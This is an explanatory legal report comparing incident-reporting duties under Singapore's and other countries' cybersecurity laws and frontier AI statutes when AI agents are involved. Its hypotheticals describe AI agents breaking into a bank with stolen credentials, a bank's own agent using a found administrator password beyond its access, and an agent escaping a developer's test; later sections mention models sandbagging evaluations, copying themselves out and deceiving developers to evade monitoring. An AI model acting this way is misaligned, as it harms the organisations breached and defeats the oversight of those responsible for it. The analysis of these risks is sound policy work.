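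In practice, the Commissioner would have to ask an overseas developer for information. One of the Commissioner's functions is to cooperate with other countries' computer emergency response teams, which could approach the developer locally. The police could also seek evidence through their foreign counterparts. A developer with customers in Singapore might well reply to an emailed request the same day, but it could choose which questions to answer.

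### A bank's timeline

At 09:00 on Thursday 10 December 2026, an analyst at a Singapore bank sees an unknown session on the designated system that holds customer accounts. The session is opening records faster than any person could read them. An outside AI agent has logged in with a stolen employee password, though the bank does not know that yet. The times are illustrative.

| When | Who tells whom | Evidence available | Deadline |
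|---|---|---|---|
| Thu 10 Dec, 09:00 | The analyst tells the incident manager, who records the time, blocks the session and saves the logs | A live session that no employee recognises | CSA's two hours begin |
| 09:40 | The bank telephones MAS | The same session log | 10:00, if the one-hour limit applies |
| 10:15 | The bank telephones CSA | The system's name, when the session began, and a sample of the records opened | 11:00 |
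| 13:00 | The security team tells the data protection officer | A database log that lists 12,000 customers | Prompt assessment |
| 17:00 | The data protection officer tells senior managers that the breach is notifiable | The number of customers, and the types of data in their records | PDPC's three days begin |
| Fri 11 Dec, 12:00 | The bank notifies the PDPC and starts telling customers | The written assessment | PDPC: Sun 13 Dec |
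| 15:00 | Investigators tell the incident manager about the stolen password | Login records and the employee's laptop | None |
| Sun 13 Dec, 08:00 | The bank sends CSA its second report | The cause, the impact and the remedies so far | 09:00 |
| Thu 24 Dec | The bank sends MAS its root-cause analysis | The investigators' findings | 24 Dec, counting from discovery |
| Tue 12 Jan 2027 | The bank sends CSA its final report | The completed investigation, with corrections to earlier reports | 12 Jan |

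The bank never had to prove that the intruder was an AI agent. The speed of the session suggests that it was, and the bank should tell CSA this because other banks may be facing the same agent. If the logs link the session to a developer's servers, the bank should also ask the developer to preserve its records before they are routinely deleted.

### Where the bank could go wrong

The bank could easily make the mistake of looking for the cause before reporting the incident to anyone. Its investigators didn't find the stolen password until 15:00 on Friday, so CSA would have received the report 28 hours late. Waiting for a crisis committee to confirm the incident would also be a mistake. If the committee met at noon on Thursday, the bank would already have missed the deadline by an hour.

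Managers may also spend MAS's one-hour reporting window debating whether an intruder who only reads records has materially affected customers. If they decide that the intruder has, their report will be late. A short call that turns out to be unnecessary does the bank very little harm.

Other errors come from treating the reports as interchangeable:

- The bank tells CSA and assumes that CSA will tell the PDPC and MAS. Each has its own legal basis and needs its own report.
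- The bank emails CSA's form without trying to telephone first.
- The bank counts three working days for the PDPC and reports on Tuesday, two days late.
- The bank puts off its data assessment because the three days start only when it reaches a conclusion. The delay can itself breach the duty to assess promptly.

Staff may also wipe and reinstall the affected server on Thursday morning to get it back into service. The bank might then be unable to state the cause in its second report, and officers could not examine the machine either. The bank should copy the server's disk and memory before staff wipe it.

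### If the system is not designated

If the agent had instead entered a marketing database connected to the bank's CII, the two-hour deadline would still apply. If the database were not connected and banking services continued normally, the bank could include the incident in its report for the last quarter of 2026. That report is due by the end of the third working day of January, which is Wednesday 6 January 2027.

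The two-hour deadline can still apply later in the investigation. If investigators discover at 15:00 on Saturday that the agent used a zero-day, the bank has until 17:00 that day to telephone CSA. A second written report is due within 72 hours of the discovery, and a final one 30 days after that. The bank therefore has to check new findings against the four circumstances throughout the investigation, including at weekends.

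A company that owns no CII has no duty to report incidents to CSA, but it can report them voluntarily through SingCERT, CSA's emergency response team. It still has duties under the PDPA, and under MAS's rules if it is a financial institution. A company that neither owns CII nor is a financial institution might not have to tell any authority if an AI agent damaged its servers but touched no personal data.

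### If the agent is the bank's own

Now suppose the intruder is the bank's own customer-service agent, which was meant to read one customer's record at a time but opened 12,000. Whether this is a reportable incident depends on how the agent got the records. If the bank had given it access to the whole database, the agent misused its access but did not hack anything. If it found an administrator's password in a shared folder and used it to log in, it gained unauthorised access, which seems to fit the first prescribed kind of incident. The regulations do not define "hacking" or require the hacker to be an outsider, so the bank should telephone CSA.

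The PDPA may treat the case more leniently, because it exempts breaches where unauthorised access to data happens only within the organisation. But if the agent sends what it reads to a model on a developer's servers, the records may have left the bank, and the exemption may not apply. The bank has good reason to keep the agent's logs, because the data protection officer would need them to find out whether the records left.

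MAS's notices cover system malfunctions as well as security incidents, so the bank may have to notify MAS however its agent got the records.

### If the developer finds out first

Finally, suppose the agent belonged to a foreign developer that was testing it. At 18:00 on Monday 7 December, one of the developer's engineers sees in the test logs that the agent has entered the bank's system. The bank doesn't notice the intrusion until 09:00 on Thursday. For those 63 hours, only the developer knows about it.

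Section 14 does not yet require a report, because it binds the bank, and the bank is not yet aware of the break-in. The rule on suppliers does not apply even if the bank is the developer's customer, because it also puts the duty on the bank and concerns break-ins at the supplier, whereas here the agent broke into the bank. The developer would have a reporting duty of that kind only if it were bound by a commitment under section 16I or designated under section 17, and both cover incidents affecting the developer's own systems. MAS's notices bind financial institutions, and the Digital Infrastructure Act will bind only its licensees.

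The PDPA comes closest to requiring the developer to report the incident. The developer's test logs may now contain the customers' records, so the PDPC could argue that the developer collected personal data without authority and now possesses it. The Act's definition of a data breach includes unauthorised collection. But the argument is weak, since the notification rule seems intended for organisations that lose data, not those that take it. Even if the argument succeeded, the developer would have to notify the PDPC and perhaps the customers, but not the bank, which is the party that can change the password.

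Sections 19 and 20 let the Commissioner require people to answer questions, but they don't require anyone to volunteer information, and the Commissioner has no reason to ask yet. An emergency direction under section 23 could require the developer to report breaches, but the minister would first have to know of the threat.

According to Chambers, IMDA's voluntary framework for generative AI recommends that organisations consider notifying the public and the government after an incident, depending on its impact and on how far AI was involved. A developer that considers notification but decides against it would still be following the recommendation.

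No Singapore rule therefore clearly requires the developer to disclose an incident. A bank that buys the developer's models could require prompt warning in its contract. But an agent that escapes from a test may enter the systems of an organisation that has never dealt with the developer and so has no such contract.

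## What cybersecurity laws elsewhere require of operators

Other countries' cybersecurity laws also put most duties on organisations that run essential services. They differ from Singapore's mainly in which events an organisation must report and whether its technology suppliers also have duties. The European Union has gone furthest with suppliers. Since September 2026, a software maker that sells there has had 24 hours to report a flaw in its product that attackers are exploiting.

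### Australia

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers 22 classes of asset in 11 sectors, from electricity networks to universities. An asset that fits one of the definitions is automatically critical infrastructure, so its operator has to work out whether the Act applies, whereas an operator in Singapore can wait for a notice. The minister can also privately declare other assets critical.

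For roughly half of those classes, the operator must keep a written risk management programme. The operator must identify each hazard that poses a material risk to the asset, reduce that risk as far as reasonably practicable, and send the regulator a board-approved report every year. The Act has no specific rule on AI, but cyberattacks are among the hazards, so an operator that ignored AI-enabled attacks in 2026 would struggle to defend its programme.

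An operator must report a cyber incident to the Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The deadline is 12 hours after the operator becomes aware of the incident if it significantly affects the asset's availability, or 72 hours if the effect is less serious, such as a loss of confidential data.

Since May 2025, a second Australian statute, the *Cyber Security Act 2024*, has required businesses to report any ransom payment within 72 hours, unless they are small and run no critical infrastructure. An AI agent that escaped from a test and demanded no money would not trigger this duty. The Act also encourages victims to share information voluntarily by making what they share inadmissible as evidence against them.

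Neither statute imposes much on a foreign AI developer. The 2024 Act applies outside Australia, but its duties fall on organisations that pay ransoms and on companies that make or sell smart devices. The 2018 Act also applies abroad, but it excludes assets located outside Australia, so a developer's servers in California are not critical infrastructure under the Act even if an Australian power company depends on them.

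### Hong Kong and Malaysia

Hong Kong's Protection of Critical Infrastructures (Computer Systems) Ordinance, in force since 1 January 2026, is closer to Singapore's Act. The authorities designate operators, mostly in eight sectors, including energy, banking and health care. They then designate the computer systems those operators' core functions depend on. They do not publish the operators' names. An operator must assess its risks at least once a year, arrange an independent audit at least every two years, and keep an office in Hong Kong.

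The operator must report an incident within 12 hours if it disrupts or is likely to disrupt a core function, and within 48 hours otherwise. It must also submit a written report within 14 days. The Ordinance can cover a system whose servers are abroad if the operator can access it in or from Hong Kong. But the duties remain with the operator, and a foreign supplier has to do only what its contract requires.

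Malaysia's Cyber Security Act 2024 also resembles Singapore's, including its licensing requirement for firms that sell penetration testing or security monitoring. It covers 11 sectors, including agriculture and defence. One or more lead agencies in each sector designate the operators and write the sector's code of practice. Operators must assess their risks yearly and have an audit every two years.

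A Malaysian operator must notify the authorities as soon as it learns that an incident has or might have occurred. It must provide details within six hours and a fuller account within 14 days. Because the duty begins with a possible incident, an operator has less excuse to wait while its staff confirm what an AI monitoring tool has detected. The Act applies to people of any nationality, inside or outside Malaysia, but only in connection with critical systems at least partly in the country.

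Neither law contains a specific duty about AI. As in Singapore, an attack by an agent counts like any other.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's law is about to change. The current rules, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, cover operators in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with larger cloud companies, search engines and online marketplaces. These organisations must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to their systems. Regulators often judge those measures with the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, whose 2025 version added material on AI-related risks.

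An operator must report an incident within 72 hours, but only if it significantly affects the operator's service. In July a speaker in the House of Lords debate published by Westminster Brief complained that organisations need to tell their regulator only after significant disruption. An AI agent could enter a power company's network, map it and stay for months, and the company would have no duty under these regulations to report it unless the intrusion significantly affected service.

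The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would close that gap. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). A year later it was still not law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026 and that the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

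Under the Bill, a first report is due within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, and both go to the NCSC as well as the regulator. Organisations would have to report intruders who have established themselves in a network but not yet done damage. The Bill defined an incident to include any event capable of causing harm. Peers debated this scope, and Baroness Neville-Jones wanted to narrow it to events likely to cause harm, according to proposed amendments in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. In September the government instead widened the kinds of data compromise that companies must consider when deciding whether to report, according to Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*.

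#### The AI amendments

The Bill as introduced covered operators and their suppliers, but in the autumn the government began using it to address AI as well. An amendment list published in August included a proposal to require regulated AI services to prove that they can neither conduct nor support attacks on critical infrastructure (MLex, *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block*, 2026). No developer could easily prove that about a general-purpose model. On 12 October the AI minister told Parliament that the government would consider how the Bill could better protect essential services, and announced a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

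A week later the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as learning how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the same clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Both descriptions could be right, since a clause can grant wide powers and leave their use to later regulations. With those regulations still to come, a developer is unlikely to know its duties on the day the Bill becomes law.

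Until then, the UK has only advice on agents. The NCSC's August advice, summarised in MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026), is much the same as CSA's in Singapore. International guidance described in Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* also recommends starting with discrete, low-risk tasks.

### The European Union

The EU's main law for operators is the NIS2 Directive, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024. Many were late, so a company has to check each country's version. NIS2 covers 18 sectors. In most of them, it applies to organisations that have at least 50 staff or exceed a financial threshold of €10 million, whether or not any official has judged them critical.

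Managers must approve the organisation's security measures, which must include risk analysis and supply-chain security. A 2024 EU regulation adds that cloud companies, data centres and some other digital businesses must review their risk assessments at least yearly and whenever there are significant changes to "operations or risks". A stronger AI model that anyone can rent clearly changes the risks, though it probably would not count as a material change to the system under Singapore's test.

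The EU's NIS2 directive requires the operators it covers to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. It mentions AI only in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs, as a tool for defenders. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) explains that an AI agent can still make several EU laws apply at once, including the AI Act and separate rules for financial firms, depending on what it does and who uses it.

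### Eight jurisdictions compared

| Jurisdiction | Who must report | First report of a serious incident | Maximum penalty | AI in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Operators of critical assets | 12 hours | A$82,500 for a company that fails to report, at the 2024 rate | No specific duty |
| Hong Kong | Designated operators | 12 hours | HK$5 million, plus daily fines | No specific duty |
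| Malaysia | Designated operators | Immediately, with details in 6 hours | RM500,000, ten years in prison, or both | No specific duty |
| UK, current rules | Essential services and larger digital providers | 72 hours | £17 million | No specific duty |
| EU, NIS2 | Medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | 24 hours | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the most important entities | Recitals only |
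| Japan | Designated infrastructure companies in 15 sectors | Set by ministerial order | ¥2 million for ignoring an order to comply | No specific duty |
| India | Practically all companies, data centres and public bodies | 6 hours | ₹10 million, one year in prison, or both | Attacks on AI systems are on the list of reportable incidents |
| China | Network operators | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | RMB 10 million, for the gravest consequences | A policy article, since January 2026 |

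Japan's duties come from a May 2025 law that required them to start by late November 2026. India's come from directions issued in 2022 by its national response team, CERT-In. The Indian directions are unusually broad, but their item on AI covers attacks that affect AI systems, not attacks that AI systems carry out.

Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. The new article on AI commits the state to support research, training data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical standards, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It also encourages the use of AI in cybersecurity, but it does not require developers to run tests or meet deadlines. Separate Chinese rules regulate companies that offer generative AI to the public.

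### What starts the deadline

The number of hours in a statute is less important than the event that starts them. Take an AI agent that enters a designated system, reads one customer's record and leaves. In Singapore the owner has two hours to report it. A Malaysian operator must report it too, and an Australian one probably has 72 hours, because someone has compromised the confidentiality of its data. In Hong Kong the operator has 48 hours if the intrusion actually harmed the system's security. An EU water company might owe no report at all, since one record is hardly a severe disruption, and neither would a British one under the current regulations. (Data protection law may still require a report in any of these places.)

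Singapore's Cybersecurity Act, like the laws of Australia, Hong Kong and Malaysia, covers only unauthorised acts, so a cooling failure that shuts down a data centre would not be reported as a cyber incident. NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on data or services, whatever the cause, so an accident like this can qualify.

The broader definition has an advantage when AI is involved, because engineers may not know in the first hours of an outage whether an outside agent, an employee's agent or a bad update caused it. An EU company can report the outage and add the cause later, while an Australian company has to decide when it knows enough to call the event unauthorised. Two companies with the same evidence may decide differently.

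### Whether suppliers and data centres have duties of their own

Australia regulates some suppliers directly, whereas Singapore mostly regulates them through their customers' contracts. In Australia, a company that stores or processes important data for a critical operator can itself count as running a critical asset, and the operator must tell the company that it is handling such data.

NIS2 applies directly to cloud companies, data centres and managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT). A cloud company from outside the EU that offers services there must appoint a representative in a member state. The British Bill would similarly cover data centres and managed service providers that serve the UK, wherever they are established, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. The firm considers the Bill narrower than NIS2 and less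 prescriptive about security measures.

The Bill as introduced would also cover a data centre that a company runs only for its own use, if the centre's computing equipment can draw at least 10 megawatts. Singapore's new security licence exempts such centres, and NIS2 does not treat them as data centre services either. A developer that trained frontier models in its own 50-megawatt centre would therefore have security duties in Britain that it would not have in Singapore.

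British regulators could also designate a "critical supplier" if an incident at the supplier could disrupt an essential service and seriously affect the economy or society. An AI developer could qualify once enough hospitals or power companies depended on its model. The developer would then have to protect its service and report incidents that affected it.

Under the Bill, digital providers, managed service providers and data centres would have to identify the customers that an incident has probably harmed and tell them. Business Quarter notes that this comes after the full report to the regulator, so a customer might wait three days. It also notes that a genuine warning telling people to change their passwords looks very much like a fraudulent one.

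None of this helps an organisation that is not a customer. NIS2 could well cover a developer that sells access to a hosted model, because its definition of a cloud service is broad. But the developer would only have to report incidents that have a significant impact on its own services. If its agent broke into a hospital while the model kept running normally, the hospital would have to report the incident under NIS2, but the developer would not.

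### Whether manufacturers owe duties for their products

Most of these laws leave operators to protect themselves with whatever products they can buy. Australia and the UK have rules for makers of consumer smart devices, such as a ban on universal default passwords. Australia's rules apply to foreign manufacturers that could reasonably be expected to know their products will be sold there. The UK has relied on voluntary codes for most other software. In its October budget, the UK government promised to consult next year on who should be liable for breaches. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, calls this potentially a landmark shift.

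The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, wherever the manufacturer is based. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must design products securely and fix flaws throughout a support period. A reporting duty started on 11 September 2026 and covers products already on the market.

A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and details within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix is available. The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

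The August campaign against print servers ended before this duty took effect. If attackers repeated it now, the maker of the print-management product would have to report the exploitation within a day, assuming it sells in the EU. The thousands of flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found would not trigger a report, because the duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw.

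#### AI software and hosted models

The Act applies to AI software that users install, such as a coding agent on a laptop. If the agent relies on a model that its maker hosts, the Act covers that model too, because it applies to remote processing that the maker designed and that the product needs to work. If the agent calls another company's model, that model is probably not covered, although the agent's maker must still take care over the components it uses.

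A model that a developer sells only through a website or an API is probably a service rather than a product under the Act, and the EU largely leaves services to NIS2. It is less clear whether open-weight models are products. The Act defines software as computer code, and a file of parameters is arguably data, though developers usually publish it with code that runs it. Free open-source software is also exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

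Even when the AI is a product, the reporting duty covers only flaws in that product. If criminals hide text on web pages that makes the coding agent send them users' passwords, they are exploiting a flaw in the agent, and its maker has to report it. If a criminal instead tells the agent to break into a hospital through a flaw in the hospital's remote-access gateway, the gateway's maker has to report the flaw. The agent's maker does not, because the agent worked as designed, even if that design is dangerous.

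Jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, fall between the two. A regulator could call the weak safeguard a vulnerability that a malicious actor exploited. The developer could reply, with slightly more support from the text, that the safeguard protects other people's computers, while the Act is about the security of the product and its users.

The clearest gap in the Cyber Resilience Act is an agent's escape from a developer's own test, because the model may not be on the market yet and no malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability. The Act therefore places significant duties on companies whose products have flaws that AI agents exploit, but very few on developers for what their agents do to others.

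### One outage under three regimes

Suppose an American cloud company's login service fails worldwide for three hours. The failure locks staff out of systems at a Melbourne hospital and a Hong Kong bank, and both have to stop important services. Twenty hours after the failure, the company discovers that an outside AI agent had deleted the service's settings. It tells customers two hours later. The hospital runs a critical asset, the bank is a designated operator, and the cloud company's European headquarters are in Ireland.

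| Who reports | To whom | What starts the deadline | First report due, counted from the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Irish authorities | The service has been completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes | About 24½ hours |
| Cloud company, for its Sydney data centre | Australian Signals Directorate | Its investigators find the intrusion, at 20 hours | 32 hours |
| Melbourne hospital | Australian Signals Directorate | The company's message, at 22 hours | 34 hours |
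| Hong Kong bank | Hong Kong's Commissioner | The company's message, at 22 hours | 34 hours |

The 30-minute threshold comes from the EU's 2024 regulation for digital businesses. An outage can cross it even if the company does not know the cause, but the company must say in its early warning whether it suspects a malicious act. European customers may also have to report the outage if it severely disrupted their own services.

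The hospital and the company each report the intrusion to the Australian agency. Their reports may disagree, because the hospital knows which wards lost their records and only the company knows about the deleted settings. The company should keep one dated record of what it knew and write every report from it. Otherwise it could tell an Irish official that the cause was unknown while telling the Australian agency about an intruder.

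The hospital and the bank depend on the company to notify them. NIS2 requires a supplier, where appropriate, to notify affected customers without undue delay. The Australian and Hong Kong laws contain no general duty of this kind, so there, as in Singapore, both customers need their contracts to require it.

Finally, suppose the company's own maintenance agent deleted the settings by mistake. The Irish report is still due, because the service was down for just as long. Under the Australian and Hong Kong laws, the duty to report the outage depends on whether the agent had authority to make the change.

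## What frontier AI laws require of developers

Four laws place duties on the developers of the most capable AI models: the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act. All four require developers to assess and reduce the dangers of their models, and three also require them to report certain incidents to a regulator. None requires a developer whose model has broken into an organisation's systems to warn that organisation.

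### Which models the laws cover

The laws identify powerful models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, counted in operations such as single additions or multiplications. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The other three laws set the threshold at 10²⁶. A developer with 20,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the AI Act's threshold in about two weeks and the others in about five months.

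| Law | In force | Training computation | Revenue test | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | More than 10²⁵ operations | None | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ | Full duties above $500 million a year | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | Full duties above $500 million a year | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
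| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | At least 10²⁶ | None for the safety duties | ₩30 million (about US$20,000) |

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. Models on sale in the EU before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to delay its rules for high-risk AI systems. The Commission's AI Office still began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models a few days later.

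California counts the computation used for fine-tuning and other later training towards its threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish a safety framework. Smaller developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York first defined large developers by computation, but switched to revenue when it amended the RAISE Act in March 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

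These laws can apply to foreign developers. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, and a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The RAISE Act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates in New York. South Korea's Act covers American companies that offer AI products there, and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises them to check their compliance before launch.

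#### Whether federal law overrides the states

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute; that takes an Act of Congress or a court ruling. New York finished amending its law three months after the order. A developer should prepare to comply unless a court ruling or new federal statute overrides the law before 1 January 2027.

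California's Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal reporting requirement instead of the state's if the federal one is at least as strict.

### Assessing whether a model can attack

The EU's AI Act requires developers to test their models and to assess and reduce systemic risks, but gives little detail. The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides that detail. Signing the code is voluntary. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act, but following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

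Every signatory has to assess "cyber offence", the risk that a model will enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. The risk includes making such attacks much easier for people who could not otherwise carry them out, for example by automating the search for flaws or the writing of exploits. The assessment has several steps:

1. Write scenarios of how the model could contribute to an attack, such as a criminal group using it against hospitals.
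2. Test the model at least as skilfully as the attackers in those scenarios would use it, including the version with the fewest safeguards.
3. Check that the model is not deliberately underperforming in the tests.
4. Estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.
5. Let qualified outside testers repeat the evaluation, unless none can be found or the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed.

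The second step matters because a model's score depends heavily on its tools and on how much computation it may use. A developer that gave its model an hour and no hacking software might conclude it was harmless, when a patient criminal could get much better results from it. The EU's AI code of practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests and defines the danger much more narrowly. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack in which a criminal directs each stage and uses the model as a tool would fall outside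 that part of the definition. The RAISE Act uses the same wording.

South Korea's Act requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, but does not single out cyberattacks. Ministry notices set out more detailed rules. Baker Botts describes drafts that cover what developers should document and how they should manage risks and incidents.

#### What a system card contains

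A system card is a developer's report on a model's test results and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, covers three kinds of cyber test. Two of them, hacking puzzles and a complete attack on a simulated network, resemble AISI's tests. In the third, the model tries to exploit known flaws in real web applications.

OpenAI compares the results with levels set in its own Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches "Critical" if it could find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such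 targets given only a general goal.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule this out, so it applied the level's safeguards. These included monitoring for misuse and limiting some advanced capabilities to vetted users.

The AI Office receives a more detailed document, called a Model Report. For each relevant test, it must include at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model was asked and what it did, so officials do not have to rely on the developer's summary. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities.

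### Setting the level at which safeguards are required

No law sets a test score above which a model needs safeguards. Under the EU's AI code of practice, each developer defines its own risk levels, which must be measurable and based on what the model can do. At least one level must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the developer decides in advance what it would do about a more dangerous model. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or users find a way around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer cannot go on to develop, release or use the model until it has reduced the risk.

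GPT-6 Astra failed every "elite" challenge in Irregular's tests but took over AISI's defended network. Two honest assessors could therefore disagree about the model's level. A developer that defined its top level in terms of product flaws would reach a different conclusion from one that defined it in terms of taking over networks.

California's law, SB 53, likewise lets developers choose their own levels, but requires large developers to comply with the framework they publish. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model rated High, in case the model acted against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI did not have them. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards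 for models that could also work independently for long periods.

The dispute suggests that a developer takes on more legal risk by writing a precise framework than a vague one. New York's law may reduce the advantage of being vague, because it requires a large developer to describe its methods "in detail", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. California's equivalent requires only a description of the developer's approach.

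### Securing the model's weights

The AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for a model and its physical infrastructure, because anyone who steals the model's weights (its trained parameters) can run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.

The EU's AI code of practice requires signatories to choose which attackers they intend to stop. These must include at least insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out, and a criminal group comparable to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Developers have to plan for a state intelligence agency, which would have far more money and time, only if they expect such an attacker.

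The required measures include:

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy of the weights
- strong encryption wherever the weights are stored or moved
- a review, at least every six months, of who can reach them
- isolated environments that prevent a model from copying itself out
- outside security reviews and simulated attacks where the risk calls for them

A developer is exempt from these measures if its model is less capable than at least one open-weight model, since a thief could download the better model instead. As open-weight models improve, more closed models will qualify for this exemption. The measures also stop applying once a developer publishes the weights itself.

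California requires a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased model weights from outsiders and its own staff, but sets no minimum standard. South Korea's Act contains no separate rule on weights, although theft would be one of the risks a developer has to manage.

These duties resemble those Singapore places on CII owners, because they protect the developer's own systems. They help other organisations only indirectly, by keeping a dangerous model away from attackers.

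### Publishing or filing the framework

EU regulators receive more safety information than the public does. A signatory has to give the AI Office its complete safety framework within five working days of approving it. It also has to submit a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market, although the AI Office can allow up to 15 more working days if it receives an interim report. For its most capable models, the signatory has to update the report at least every six months unless an exception applies, such as the imminent release of a better model. It has to publish summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

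California requires a large developer to publish its framework on its website and review it every year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, which can be part of a system card. A Singapore hospital could read these documents before buying access to the model, but the developer can remove details that would harm its trade secrets, its cybersecurity or public safety.

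SB 53 also covers models that a developer has not released. Normally every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are confidential.

New York has an additional filing requirement. From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the statements. The department can make further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance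 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so New York's requirements could soon diverge from California's.

In South Korea, the developer submits the results of its safety measures to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

### Reporting an incident

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The firm notes that industry has criticised many of these terms as vague. The EU's AI code of practice sets deadlines for reporting these incidents and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list.

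California and New York require a report of any "critical safety incident", which can be any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

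| Law | Incident | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
| EU | Serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights and cyberattacks | 5 days | The same |
| EU | Death | 10 days | The same |
| EU | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | The same |
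| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| California | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
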